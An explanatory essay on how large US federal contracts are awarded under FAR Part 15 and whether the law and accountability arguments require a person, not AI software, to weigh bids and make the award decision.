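# Must People Decide High-Stakes Government Procurement? The Legal, Financial and Security Case

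## How a large government contract is awarded and where AI is used

Government procurement is the purchase of goods, services and construction work by public bodies. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), describes the US government as the world's largest buyer. Federal officials make small purchases under simplified procedures. For the largest purchases, an agency usually invites companies to submit written proposals, evaluates them against published criteria, and chooses a winner, sometimes after negotiating with several bidders. Officials call this process source selection.

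The main rules for awarding a large federal contract are in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the executive branch's purchasing rulebook. Edwards, in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* (2025), considers Part 15 the most important part of the regulation because it covers the government's largest and most important purchases. Agencies have begun to use AI in these purchases, mostly to prepare documents before a competition opens and sometimes to help read the bids. As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

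In 2025 the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, began posting a rewritten version of each part, including Part 15, for agencies to follow ahead of formal rulemaking. Virtually all agencies now follow the rewritten versions, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), a law firm alert. The council formally proposed the new Part 15 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final rule. The new version keeps broadly the same sequence of steps but gives officials more discretion at some of them.

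### From a need to a request for proposals

A purchase begins when part of an agency needs something. Its program staff research what companies already sell and write a statement of work that describes what the contractor must do. A contracting officer, the official with written authority to bind the government to a contract, works with them from early on.

Before the competition opens, the team also writes a source selection plan. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's deskbook for its own staff (DIA, 2010), the plan covers the requirement, the evaluators, and the factors and method they will use to rate proposals. The source selection authority (SSA), the official who makes the award decision and is accountable for it, approves the plan before the agency releases anything to bidders.

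The choice of SSA depends largely on the value of the purchase. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026), the contracting officer fills the role unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense required a separate appointment for purchases of $100 million or more in an edition of its procedures that the Defense Department replaced in 2022. Under DIA's deskbook, the contracting officer normally decides up to $10 million, a division chief or deputy decides up to $100 million, and the head of the agency's contracting activity or that person's deputy decides above that. DIA wants someone senior enough to be "fully accountable for the results of the decision".

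The choice of evaluation factors strongly influences the result. The agency must consider price or cost, with a narrow exception for some contracts with several winners. It must also consider some measure of quality and, normally, the bidder's past performance on similar work. The agency chooses any other factors. DIA advises its staff to ask whether a better offer on each proposed factor has value to the government, and whether the government would pay more for it. If early delivery brings no benefit, for example, it should not be a factor, or should rank low.

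The contracting officer then issues the solicitation, which for this kind of purchase is a request for proposals. It lists the evaluation factors and their relative importance, including whether the non-price factors together weigh significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. The agency does not have to disclose its rating method. From this point, evaluators may credit or penalize a proposal only on the published factors, so an evaluator or software that rewards anything else breaks the rules of the competition.

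### Reading and comparing the proposals

Part of a proposal is an offer, meaning promises that will bind the company if it wins. Much of the rest is information that does not bind the company, such as descriptions of its experience and methods, and evaluators spend much of their effort on it. Edwards complains that many officials still confuse the two.

The evaluation board measures each proposal against the solicitation and reports its strengths, weaknesses and ratings to the SSA. At DIA, the board typically has separate teams for the technical approach, past performance and cost. On some purchases, a council of senior advisers then compares the proposals with one another. If there is no council, the board does this too.

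Evaluators can use almost any form of rating, including colors, adjectives, numerical weights and rankings, but the file must contain the strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks that support the evaluation. The board's report is therefore mostly reasoned prose about specific passages in the proposals, a kind of text that language models produce easily.

Evaluators analyze cost separately. When a company commits to a fixed price, they can usually just compare the competing prices. When the government will instead reimburse the company's actual costs, a low estimate may be a poor guide to the final bill, so evaluators have to work out what the job would realistically cost with each bidder. DIA tells its staff to base the selection on that "most probable cost" instead of the bidder's own figure.

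An agency can award the contract based on the first proposals if it announced in the solicitation that it might. Otherwise, the contracting officer negotiates with a smaller group of companies, called the competitive range. Under the codified rule, this group consists of the companies with the most highly rated proposals. Under the rewritten rule, it consists of those whose proposals the contracting officer considers "best suited for further negotiation", as Koses (2025) explains to staff of the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*. The rewritten rule also lets the contracting officer reopen talks with one bidder without reopening them with the others. Both changes give the contracting officer more discretion.

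Bargaining toward an agreement is uncommon in the negotiations that usually follow. As Edwards describes the traditional practice, the contracting officer tells each company about its deficiencies and significant weaknesses, perhaps suggests some changes, and asks for a better proposal. In the Defense Department, the evaluation board drafts the written notices that list a bidder's problems, and the contracting officer and a lawyer review them. Companies still in the competitive range then submit final revisions, which the board evaluates.

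### The decision, the debriefing and the protest

How much the SSA has left to decide depends on the award method the agency chose at the start. Suppose two companies bid to run a test range. One offers an acceptable plan for $400 million, and the other offers one for $430 million that the board rates clearly better.

If the agency has chosen the "lowest price technically acceptable" method, the acceptable proposal with the lowest price wins. Evaluators check each proposal against minimum standards but do not rank those that pass, and the agency may not pay more for a better plan. Once the evaluators have decided which proposals are acceptable, only the prices remain to be compared. People exercise judgment earlier, when they set the minimum standards and decide that the lowest acceptable price will give the best value.

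In a best-value tradeoff, the SSA has to decide whether the better plan is worth another $30 million. Either answer can be right, but under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the perceived benefits of the more expensive proposal must merit the additional cost, and the file must contain the reasons. The SSA does not have to put a dollar value on the benefits. DIA's deskbook treats the tradeoff as the most effective method for most of the agency's purchases. The regulation's rewritten Part 15 adds other approaches, including choosing the highest technically rated proposal with a fair and reasonable price.

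The SSA records the choice and the reasons for it in a source selection decision document. The SSA may draw on the board's report and others' analyses, but US law requires the decision to represent the SSA's independent judgment. The contracting officer then awards the contract.

Losing bidders receive notice and can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the result. A company that still believes the agency broke its own rules can file a bid protest, a legal challenge to a competition's terms or outcome. It may protest to the agency itself, to a federal court, or to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, which also rules on these disputes. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) notes that a debriefing may not include the decision document. Under a rule that the FAR Council proposed in June 2026, a company that protests to the agency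 would get a redacted copy of that document where independent review of its protest is available.

### What AI does before the bids arrive

George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) distinguishes between three kinds of AI tools. Some software applies fixed rules, for example to count pages or find a missing attachment, and anyone can check why it gave a particular answer. Machine-learning models sort and classify text using patterns in their training data. Generative models can summarize a proposal, draft an evaluation narrative or recommend strengths and weaknesses, but nobody can fully trace their output back to a set of rules.

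The strongest evidence of generative AI in daily use comes from the US Army, and most of it concerns work done before proposals arrive. Rodriguez (2026), in *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*, reports that a brigade based at Fort Hood, Texas, began using three AI agents in all its offices on April 8, 2026. One handles market research reports, another helps develop statements of work, and the third reviews those statements. Three centers of the Army Contracting Command began testing prototypes in January, including a tool for the package of documents that shows what the government is buying and how the purchase meets the law. The tool can cut work on the package from weeks to hours, according to Christ (2026), in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*.

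Contracting staff also use AI to look up the rules. The command keeps key regulatory documents in a workspace in CamoGPT, an Army chatbot, and has introduced a tool that summarizes meeting transcripts, according to the U.S. Army's *Game On*. Koses ends the memo on the rewritten Part 15 by advising staff with questions to try the General Services Administration's chatbot first.

None of these uses of AI selects the winner, and George Mason University counts compliance checks, data extraction and document organization among the lower-risk ones. But a drafting tool can still affect who wins. If an AI-written statement of work describes the need in terms that only one company's product fits, or omits an important requirement, the mistake affects every later evaluation, because evaluators may judge proposals only by what the solicitation contains.

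### What AI does with the bids

There is less public evidence of how AI is used after proposals come in. One well-documented tool is the Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant (DORA), a bot that helps contracting officers establish whether a company is fit to receive a contract. It automates an existing routine. Jewell (2026), who heads an innovation branch at the Army's Detroit Arsenal contracting center, stresses in *AI in Contracting* that the contracting officer still makes the determination.

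The U.S. Army's *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements* reports that one purchasing team used a closed AI system designed to simplify source selection evaluations, and that the system greatly shortens them. U.S. Special Operations Command has told bidders for one of its contracts that it "may employ AI" to summarize proposals, check them for compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. The notice, quoted in Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, reserves all final judgments to government personnel. It establishes permission and intent to use AI, but not whether the command did so or for which of these tasks.

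Outsiders can have trouble finding out whether AI was used, even after an award. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over a contract of roughly $450 million at White Sands. The losing bidder alleges that AI invented a weakness in its proposal. The Army's position, according to an account posted by the law firm Tully Rinckey, is that the source selection authority (SSA) did not use AI. The bidder says the Army would not disclose whether the evaluation board did.

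Evaluators may also use AI without their agencies' knowledge. An article in the National Law Review describes "shadow AI", in which evaluators may turn to chatbots without authorization to summarize long proposals, compare bidders or draft the board's consensus report. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. It advises bidders to listen closely at the debriefing, which may offer the first sign. Official inventories are an imperfect check because agencies don't always publish them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its required list of AI uses. The documented cases are probably an undercount, but the number of missing cases is unknown.

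More capable tools are in development. ExecutiveGov reported that the Army expected to fund two AI source selection tools in fiscal year 2026 through its small-business research program. In April 2026 the Army gave the company Valid Evaluation an 18-month contract worth up to $2 million to develop AI for proposal evaluation, according to the contract database HigherGov.

Jewell's list of what AI "can and should" do goes further than the uses on record. A tool would check thousands of lines in a cost proposal and suggest an ideal unit price for each element, so that the analyst looks only at the differences. It would also simulate the other side in practice negotiations. During evaluation, it would help narrow the field of bidders, flag omissions in proposals, and draft narratives. Jewell wants AI to produce documents that are 70 to 90 percent finished, which a professional would then question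 and complete.

George Mason University expects agencies to move in stages, from administrative help to analysis and only later to tools that influence qualitative ratings or tradeoffs. The line between these stages is less clear than that. The university's article lists summarization among the safer functions to start with, but its cautionary example is about summaries. In that hypothetical case, an agency receives twenty proposals of several hundred pages each and uses AI to summarize them by evaluation factor. People still read the proposals and assign the ratings. A losing company then argues that the summaries left out the features that set its proposal apart, and the evaluators can't explain why the tool emphasized some passages over others. Summaries direct evaluators' attention, which may well determine which strengths they find in several thousand pages of proposals.

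Officials who promote these tools agree that the tools should support human judgment and that a person should make the final decision. But the SSA signs only after many smaller decisions about what to ask for, which factors to publish, whether a passage on page 240 of a proposal is a strength, and which companies stay in the competitive range. Software can now help with all of these decisions. Which of them must a person make, and why?

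## What it means for a person to judge an award

An agency that promises to leave an award to human judgment may mean any of four things. It may mean that a person holds the legal power to make the award and signs the decision. It may mean that a person compares the bids and decides how much each advantage is worth. It may also mean that a person can explain why the winner won, or that a person can reject the software's output and choose something else.

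An agency can provide one of these without the others. A cabinet secretary can sign a contract without having compared the bids, and an analyst who built a scoring model can explain its results without having the power to change them. When U.S. Special Operations Command told bidders that government personnel would make all final judgments, it clearly promised authority and probably the power of rejection, but it did not say who would weigh the bids.

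The distinction matters because people in these positions serve different purposes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers often require a human in an automated process without saying what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles. A person may correct the machine's errors, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, show respect to the people affected, or take responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, be there to preserve a job, or be there just to show that something has been done.

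Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains the result must understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. If the agency only wants someone to blame, Crootof and colleagues write, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". Weighing fits poorly among their nine roles because a person who does it is making the decision with a machine's help, while most of the roles describe a person added to a machine's decision.

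### Four awards

Four simple cases show how far apart these meanings can be.

| Case | Authority | Weighing | Explanation | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest price wins a sealed competition | Yes | Only before bids arrive | Yes | On narrow grounds |
| Software rejects a bid over the page limit | Not over the rejection | Only when officials set the limit | Yes | Only if the agency adds a review |
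| An official signs an AI-written tradeoff after ten minutes | Yes | No | Barely | On paper |
| An official writes the tradeoff from facts an AI extracted | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but not of omissions |

Suppose an agency uses sealed bids to buy a standard road-building job worth $300 million. Companies submit their prices, an official opens them together, and the lowest bid that meets the terms wins if the company is fit to do the work. A contracting officer signs the contract, and the result is easy to explain. But nobody weighs the merits of the bids, because officials set the criteria before the competition opened. The contracting officer can reject a bid that departs from the terms, but can't pass over the lowest price because the next company seems better. Anyone who insists that a person must weigh the bids in every large award would have to object to sealed bidding too, even when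 no computer is involved.

The page limit is a similar case with less human involvement. Suppose the limit is 100 pages and an upload portal rejects a proposal of 103. The reason is clear, but no official exercised any authority over this bid, and without a review nobody can reverse the result. Usually this does little harm. But if the three extra pages are a cover sheet and two blanks, someone has to decide whether they count, because the rule is less complete than it looked. Crootof and colleagues use the term "situational correction" for a person's adjustment of an output that is right in general but wrong in the case at hand. An official with the power to reject the portal's output could make that correction in a minute, without judging the merits of the proposal.

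In both of these cases officials apply a rule. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether people subject to government decisions have a right to have a human make them, and uses the legal distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. What a standard requires, such as an order to drive reasonably, becomes clear only when someone applies it. Huq argues that where the law uses a rule, the unexpected facts a human reviewer might notice are mostly irrelevant, so human review rarely adds much.

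A best-value tradeoff applies a standard, because the regulation doesn't define how much benefit justifies a higher price. The size of a contract is therefore a poor guide to how much human judgment the award needs. A $300 million road contract that goes to the lowest bidder needs less judgment at the time of award than a $2 million training contract that requires a tradeoff between two programs.

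In the test range example, one company bids $400 million and another offers a better plan for $430 million. Suppose an AI drafts a tradeoff that recommends the better plan, and the source selection authority (SSA) reads the draft and signs it after ten minutes. That is enough time to see that the document is coherent, but not to find out whether the better plan is worth another $30 million. The SSA can repeat the draft's reasons, which may be good ones. But Crootof and colleagues warn that unless the person understands the basis for a machine's recommendation, the explanation is little more than a rationalization after the fact. The SSA can also reject the draft, but has learned almost nothing that would justify doing so.

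Nevada has planned something similar for unemployment benefits. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. The state hoped to cut the time each ruling takes from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the ruling would sign it, but if the referee disagreed and revised it, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The extra work and scrutiny may discourage referees from disagreeing, in addition to people's tendency to trust automated advice too much.

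Senior officials already sign many documents they didn't write, and an SSA who spent ten minutes on a draft by human staff would have weighed the decision no more than if an AI had written it. But someone on the staff would have weighed it, and the SSA could call that person in and ask about it. With the AI's draft, perhaps nobody in the agency ever considered whether the better plan was worth the money.

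In the last case, the SSA works from a list of facts that an AI pulled out of the proposals, decides which of them matter, and writes the tradeoff. This comes close to human judgment in all four senses. The SSA can check each item against the proposal and strike out errors, but can't tell from the list what the AI left out. If the cheaper company already has a trained crew living near the range and the AI missed this, the SSA may weigh the listed facts carefully and still choose badly. The obvious remedy is for evaluators to read the proposals as well, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

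### The argument from accountability

An agency can provide authority and rejection cheaply, by keeping a signature line and an override. Weighing takes up a senior official's time, so it needs a better defense. The main one is an argument about accountability:

1. Large awards require someone to weigh goods that have no common measure, such as safety, speed and price.
2. That weighing is a public choice, and someone must answer for it.
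3. Only a person can answer for a choice.
4. So a person must do the weighing.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They show that a person must answer for the weighing, but people often answer for things that others did, as a ship's captain answers for the crew. The argument also needs the premise that nobody can properly answer for a weighing they neither did nor were in a position to check. Much of the disagreement is about this unstated premise.

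The case for human judgment here has to rest mainly on accountability, because some other common reasons for wanting a human decision are weaker in procurement. One is dignity, the idea that it is degrading for a machine to decide a person's fate. Crootof and colleagues think this matters less for decisions that don't affect anyone's dignity, such as predicting sewer maintenance. When software denies a company a contract, the company loses money and its employees may suffer, but the company has hardly been demeaned.

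Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, whether people base it on accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning, or effects on society. But that analysis covers individuals who receive benefits or face coercion, such as welfare claimants and criminal defendants, so it doesn't settle what officials owe the public when they spend $430 million of its money.

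### Setting the weights in advance

If safety and price have no common measure, an agency can create one. Suppose the solicitation for the test range had offered 40 points for price and 60 for quality. The $400 million bid would get all 40 price points, and the $430 million bid would get proportionally fewer, 400/430 × 40, or 37.2. If the evaluators marked the cheaper plan at 70 out of 100 for quality and the better plan at 85, the two plans would earn 42 and 51 quality points. The better plan would win by 88.2 to 82, a result that a spreadsheet can calculate.

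Under these weights, the more expensive bid loses 2.8 points for its extra $30 million and needs about 4.7 more marks for quality to make them up, so each mark is worth roughly $6.5 million. Officials set that price, perhaps without realizing it, when they chose weights of 40 and 60.

So a person still did some weighing, but earlier. Huq argues more generally that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose a system's design, training data and goals. On this view, the demand for a human decision is about when people take part. An agency could involve its people at the start and decide the rest by arithmetic.

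This is a good objection to the claim that every large award requires someone to weigh the bids after they arrive, but a weaker one to the kind of tradeoff that US agencies actually use. The formula can't be applied until the bids have their marks of 70 and 85, and an evaluator who gives a plan 85 has already combined its staffing, safety and schedule into one number. If an AI assigns the marks, it has done much of the weighing, and the published formula only makes the process look settled. Also, a US solicitation normally ranks quality and price only roughly. How much more to pay for better quality stays open until the bids are in, so an official can give proper credit for a benefit that nobody foresaw.

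Could an AI settle the exchange rate instead? Huq is sceptical of a right to a human decision, but he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions that involve ethical or other normative judgments, or that offer no measurable quantity to predict. The most sophisticated proposal for automated adjudication, by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, works only if the law has a single aim, such as efficiency, and Huq replies that public law rarely does.

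That argument, made in 2020, was about tools that make predictions from past data. Language models now write fluent tradeoffs, so the doubt that machines can produce such reasoning at all is outdated. It is still hard to check whether the weighing is any good, because the agency learns how the winner performs but never how the losers would have performed. It therefore has no set of right answers to test a model against.

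The same is true of people. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* describes well-documented errors and biases in public administration that come from human cognition and group decision-making. Nobody can show that an SSA values a better plan more accurately than a model would. The case for the SSA has to be that this person has the authority to choose on the public's behalf and will have to answer for the choice.

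### Whether people know their own reasons

People may not be able to answer for their choices in the way the argument assumes. Huq argues that other people's minds are as much black boxes as machine-learning systems are, and there is no generally accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain. A source selection authority who writes that a staffing plan justified the extra $30 million may really have responded to a familiar company name.

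It may even be easier to test what influenced a machine's recommendation than a person's. An agency can delete the staffing plan from the proposal, rerun the model, and see whether the recommendation changes. Huq cites research on this sort of counterfactual test. An SSA who has read the staffing plan can't be made to forget it and judge the proposal afresh.

The SSA answers for an award partly by committing to reasons that other people can check, so this objection does not succeed even if the SSA cannot accurately report what caused the decision. If the document praises the winner's staffing plan and the plan is no better than the competitor's, the reason fails, whatever the SSA was thinking. The SSA may then have to defend the choice to superiors or to Congress, and may lose the job. A model has no career or reputation to lose, although an agency can switch it off if it performs badly.

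A more sweeping objection is that governments often don't answer for their choices. The Supreme Court turns away most cases without giving reasons, and trial judges rule on evidence the same way. Huq argues that the number of such decisions counts against any general demand for reasons. That seems right, but the accountability argument doesn't need a general demand, because US procurement rules require written reasons for a tradeoff.

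### Who answers for the tool

If a person must take the consequences, the officials who adopted the tool could do so. They could publish what it is supposed to reward, test it, and accept the blame if it works badly.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, give the best version of this view. They write about agencies that make rules and decide individual cases, but much of their reasoning also applies to procurement. People have to specify an algorithm's objective before it can run. Officials can change the specification, reject the output, or shut the system down. Agency heads already rely on aides whose work they can override, and nobody thinks this gives away their authority. Coglianese and Lehr see the algorithm as a measuring tool, much like the thermometers food regulators use when they decide how cold fish should be stored.

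They support this with a 2004 appeals court case, *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The Federal Communications Commission limited how many radio stations one owner could hold in a local market, and it used measurements by a private company, Arbitron, to apply those limits. The court accepted this because the commission remained the "sole arbiter" of whether a combination of stations served the public interest. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggests that responsible use of machine learning might even serve expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does.

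The comparison with measurement fits much of what software does with bids, such as counting pages and extracting prices, but it doesn't fit weighing quality against price. Arbitron measured the market, and the commission decided what was good for the public. A tool that determines that a better plan is worth another $30 million is doing the commission's part of the job. The officials who adopted the tool settled that question in advance only if they gave it an exchange rate between quality and money. An instruction to find the best value contains no such rate, so nobody in the agency chose the one the output implies.

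Huq would reply that we should judge a system by whether it is flawed as a whole, not by a mistake in one case. Criminal courts, for example, use a standard of proof that tolerates some wrongful convictions. This argument is persuasive for a benefits office that decides thousands of similar claims, where the people who chose the tool can answer for it by pointing to its error rate. Huq considers machine decisions plausible only for this kind of work, with high volumes and plenty of historical data. But an agency may award a contract to run a test range once in a decade, and a taxpayer who asks about that one contract gets a weak answer if the agency can say only that the tool is usually right.

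That leaves the person who signs. According to Crootof and colleagues, it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. The SSA who signs after ten minutes has the power, and probably the judgment, but not the information or the time. The officials who adopted the tool have never seen the bids. So although the SSA and these officials each approved part of the process, none of them is in a position to answer for this award.

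In such cases, people tend to blame whoever was closest. The researcher M.C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and calls for laws that assign responsibility without making scapegoats.

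This supports the unstated premise that punishing someone for a choice they couldn't check is unfair and does little to improve the next choice.

Under this argument, the SSA may still use an AI draft. Suppose the SSA spends two days with the draft, reads the disputed passages in both proposals, questions the evaluators, and decides that the draft gives staffing too much weight. The SSA can then answer for the award, no matter who or what wrote the draft. The SSA has to decide the weights, which takes much more than a signature but doesn't require writing every word.

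A person with this much control may also make the award worse. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from mandatory sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Huq also cites two studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* concludes from this that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the European version of the right has failed on all counts, and wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

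There is also evidence that human review reduces errors. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved. Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44 percent with a human reviewer, which is much lower but still far too high.

All of these except the sentencing example concern questions with a true answer, such as whether someone committed fraud or later reoffended. Error rates are little help in choosing who should decide whether a staffing plan is worth $30 million, because that isn't such a question. Accountability is a good reason for a person to decide it. But whether the proposal contains the staffing plan is factual, and an SSA who overrules a reliable extraction tool on that point may well make the award worse. Who should search several hundred pages for the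 plan depends on accuracy and cost.

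## What United States law requires of the person who decides

No US procurement rule expressly forbids agencies from letting software choose who wins a contract, but four older rules come close. One limits who can sign a contract for the government, and another bars agencies from hiring contractors for certain kinds of government work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) also requires the source selection authority (SSA) to exercise independent judgment. *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety, requires agencies to give good reasons for what they do.

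These rules were written to address employees who made promises without authority, consultants who did officials' jobs, officials who signed whatever their staff gave them, and agencies that changed policy without explanation. Each rule therefore applies to some uses of AI but not others.

| Rule | Software makes the award | A contractor makes the award | An official signs without judging | Nobody can explain the result |
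|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer's authority | Barred | Barred in practice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Work reserved for government employees | Unclear | Barred | Barred if a contractor in effect decided | Allowed |
| Independent judgment | Barred | Not addressed | Barred | Barred |
| Reasoned decision-making | Not addressed | Not addressed | Allowed if the record contains good reasons | Barred |

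### The power to sign

Statute gives the head of each agency the power to make contracts, according to the Public Contracting Institute, a training provider. Subpart 1.6 of the FAR governs how agencies delegate that power. Only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. A senior official appoints each of them in writing after considering the candidate's training, experience, and "judgment, character, and reputation". The FAR defines a contracting officer as "a person", so on any natural reading software can't hold the appointment. The government can also disown a promise made by someone who lacked authority to make it, so a company that started work on an award from software alone might have no contract.

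The SSA has to be human too, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows only the contracting officer or "another individual" to fill the role. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor, because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an individual and that word ordinarily means a human being. The case was about a different law, but the same court hears appeals in bid protests.

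None of this specifies how the contracting officer must choose. Subpart 1.6 makes the officer responsible for checking that an award meets all legal requirements and for seeking specialists' advice, but an officer could comply while approving a machine's choice at the press of a button. In the largest competitions, a separate source selection authority (SSA) may make the choice. Subpart 1.6 therefore guarantees little more than that a person holds the legal power and signs.

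### Work reserved for government employees

Under US law, a task is "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines the term and requires agencies to list each year the work their employees do that is not inherently governmental. The definition includes making value judgments in decisions for the government but excludes gathering information and giving advice. FAR 7.503 bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions. Its examples include "awarding contracts" and "participating as a voting member on any source selection boards".

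These rules govern outsourcing, so they distinguish government employees from private companies, and software is neither. On a narrow reading, an AI tool is equipment, like a spreadsheet. The employee who uses it is doing the work, so the ban doesn't apply. On a broader reading, the ban applies whether the vendor supplies people or software. An agency that paid a company for a system that picked winning bidders would be using a contract to perform the function, which FAR 7.503 forbids.

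The broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the ban, but oddly the ban would then not cover a model built by an agency's own staff, even though a losing bidder would have just as much reason to object to such a model.

A 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the budget office's procurement arm, contains a more useful test. A contractor may develop options for an official, but the agency has gone too far if the contractor's work is so close to final that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. Jewell, at the Army's Detroit Arsenal, wants AI to produce documents that are 70 to 90 percent finished. If a consultant handed the SSA a tradeoff that close to finished, the agency's lawyers would have to consider this test. The same draft from a vendor's model should arguably concern them just as much.

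Short of that point, contractors may even help evaluate proposals, although the FAR restricts the use of "support contractor personnel" for this and generally lets an agency pay them only if no qualified government staff are available. By analogy, AI may analyze bids but may not vote on them. Whether a model's rating counts as a vote depends on how the board uses it. The rating is one vote in five if the board averages it with those of four evaluators, but it isn't a vote if the evaluators read it, argue about it and then reach their own rating.

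### Independent judgment

FAR 15.308 comes closest to requiring a person to weigh the bids. It provides that the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment", where the SSA is the source selection authority. The decision must also rest on a comparison of the proposals against all the published criteria, and the file must contain the rationale for any tradeoffs "made or relied on by the SSA". Because the rule covers tradeoffs the SSA relied on, an SSA who relies on one drafted by a model must document the reasons for it, and the model's score does not count as a reason.

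Other provisions give the SSA duties that are difficult to perform from a summary. The SSA must ensure that evaluators use only the published factors, which is hard if nobody knows what the tool rewards. The SSA must also decide which of a bidder's past contracts are similar enough to be relevant.

The source selection authority (SSA) can leave most of the work to others, according to the case law. In one dispute, the Social Security Administration received two proposals for information technology services and chose Leidos over Peraton, the incumbent. Peraton protested that the contracting officer, who was also the source selection authority, had not exercised independent judgment. PubKGroup's *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work* recounts that a contract specialist had done most of the work on the award summary. GAO denied the protest because the specialist had worked under the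 contracting officer's supervision and the contracting officer had made the tradeoff herself.

The purchase was a task order, an order under an existing contract. Agencies make many large purchases this way, under a separate part of the FAR. GAO still asked whether the SSA had exercised independent judgment, so an agency can't count on avoiding that question by using a task order.

The Public Contracting Institute's *Independent Judgment of Source Selection Authority* quotes another decision in which GAO went further, saying that an SSA does not fail to exercise independent judgment merely by following the evaluators' recommendations without independently reviewing all the documents. The US Court of Federal Claims, which also hears bid protests, took a similar view in *ATSC Aviation* (2019), holding that an SSA need not duplicate the board's analysis or document every detail behind the decision.

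In *Information Sciences* (2006), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the General Services Administration had broken FAR 15.308 because its SSA had neither exercised independent judgment nor documented it. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, draws two further limits from later cases. The SSA may adopt the evaluation team's analyses but must add some analysis or rationale, as the court explained in a 2007 ruling in the same dispute. Under *Serco* (2008), an agency must also do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of the proposals.

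In a dispute over a NASA contract, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims told the agency to reconsider its choice between two companies and explain it in detail. The court expected the new decision to reflect the source selection authority's independent judgment, and the evaluation board's new findings to reflect the board's independent evaluation. The order bound only NASA, but it may interest the losing bidder in the White Sands lawsuit, who wants to know whether the evaluation board in that case used AI.

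The rule forbids rubber-stamping, but under these cases courts will often fail to detect it. If the SSA signs a draft after ten minutes, the decision will probably survive as long as the draft compares the proposals and gives reasons that fit them. Judges examine the document and seldom ask how long the official spent on it, and the Supreme Court discouraged inquiries into officials' mental processes in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Courts therefore mostly detect rubber-stamping when the document itself shows signs of it, and a language model can easily produce a document without those signs.

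Disagreeing with the evaluators can be riskier for an SSA than agreeing with them. GAO accepts that an SSA may overrule the board, but the SSA's own judgment must be reasonable, consistent with the solicitation and adequately documented. In one decision reproduced on Wifcon, a website that collects protest decisions, the board had found specific problems with a company's staffing and the SSA removed that weakness from the evaluation. GAO could not find that the SSA's judgment was reasonable. An SSA who disagrees has to supply new reasons instead of relying on the board's. If the file contains an AI-written evaluation, the SSA has the same incentive to accept it, as Nevada's benefits referees would.

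### Reasons a court can check

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned a regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had concluded that the automatic belts would do little good, but had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Judges can't uphold a decision for reasons the agency didn't give. Congress has applied the same standard to contract awards that companies challenge in the Court of Federal Claims.

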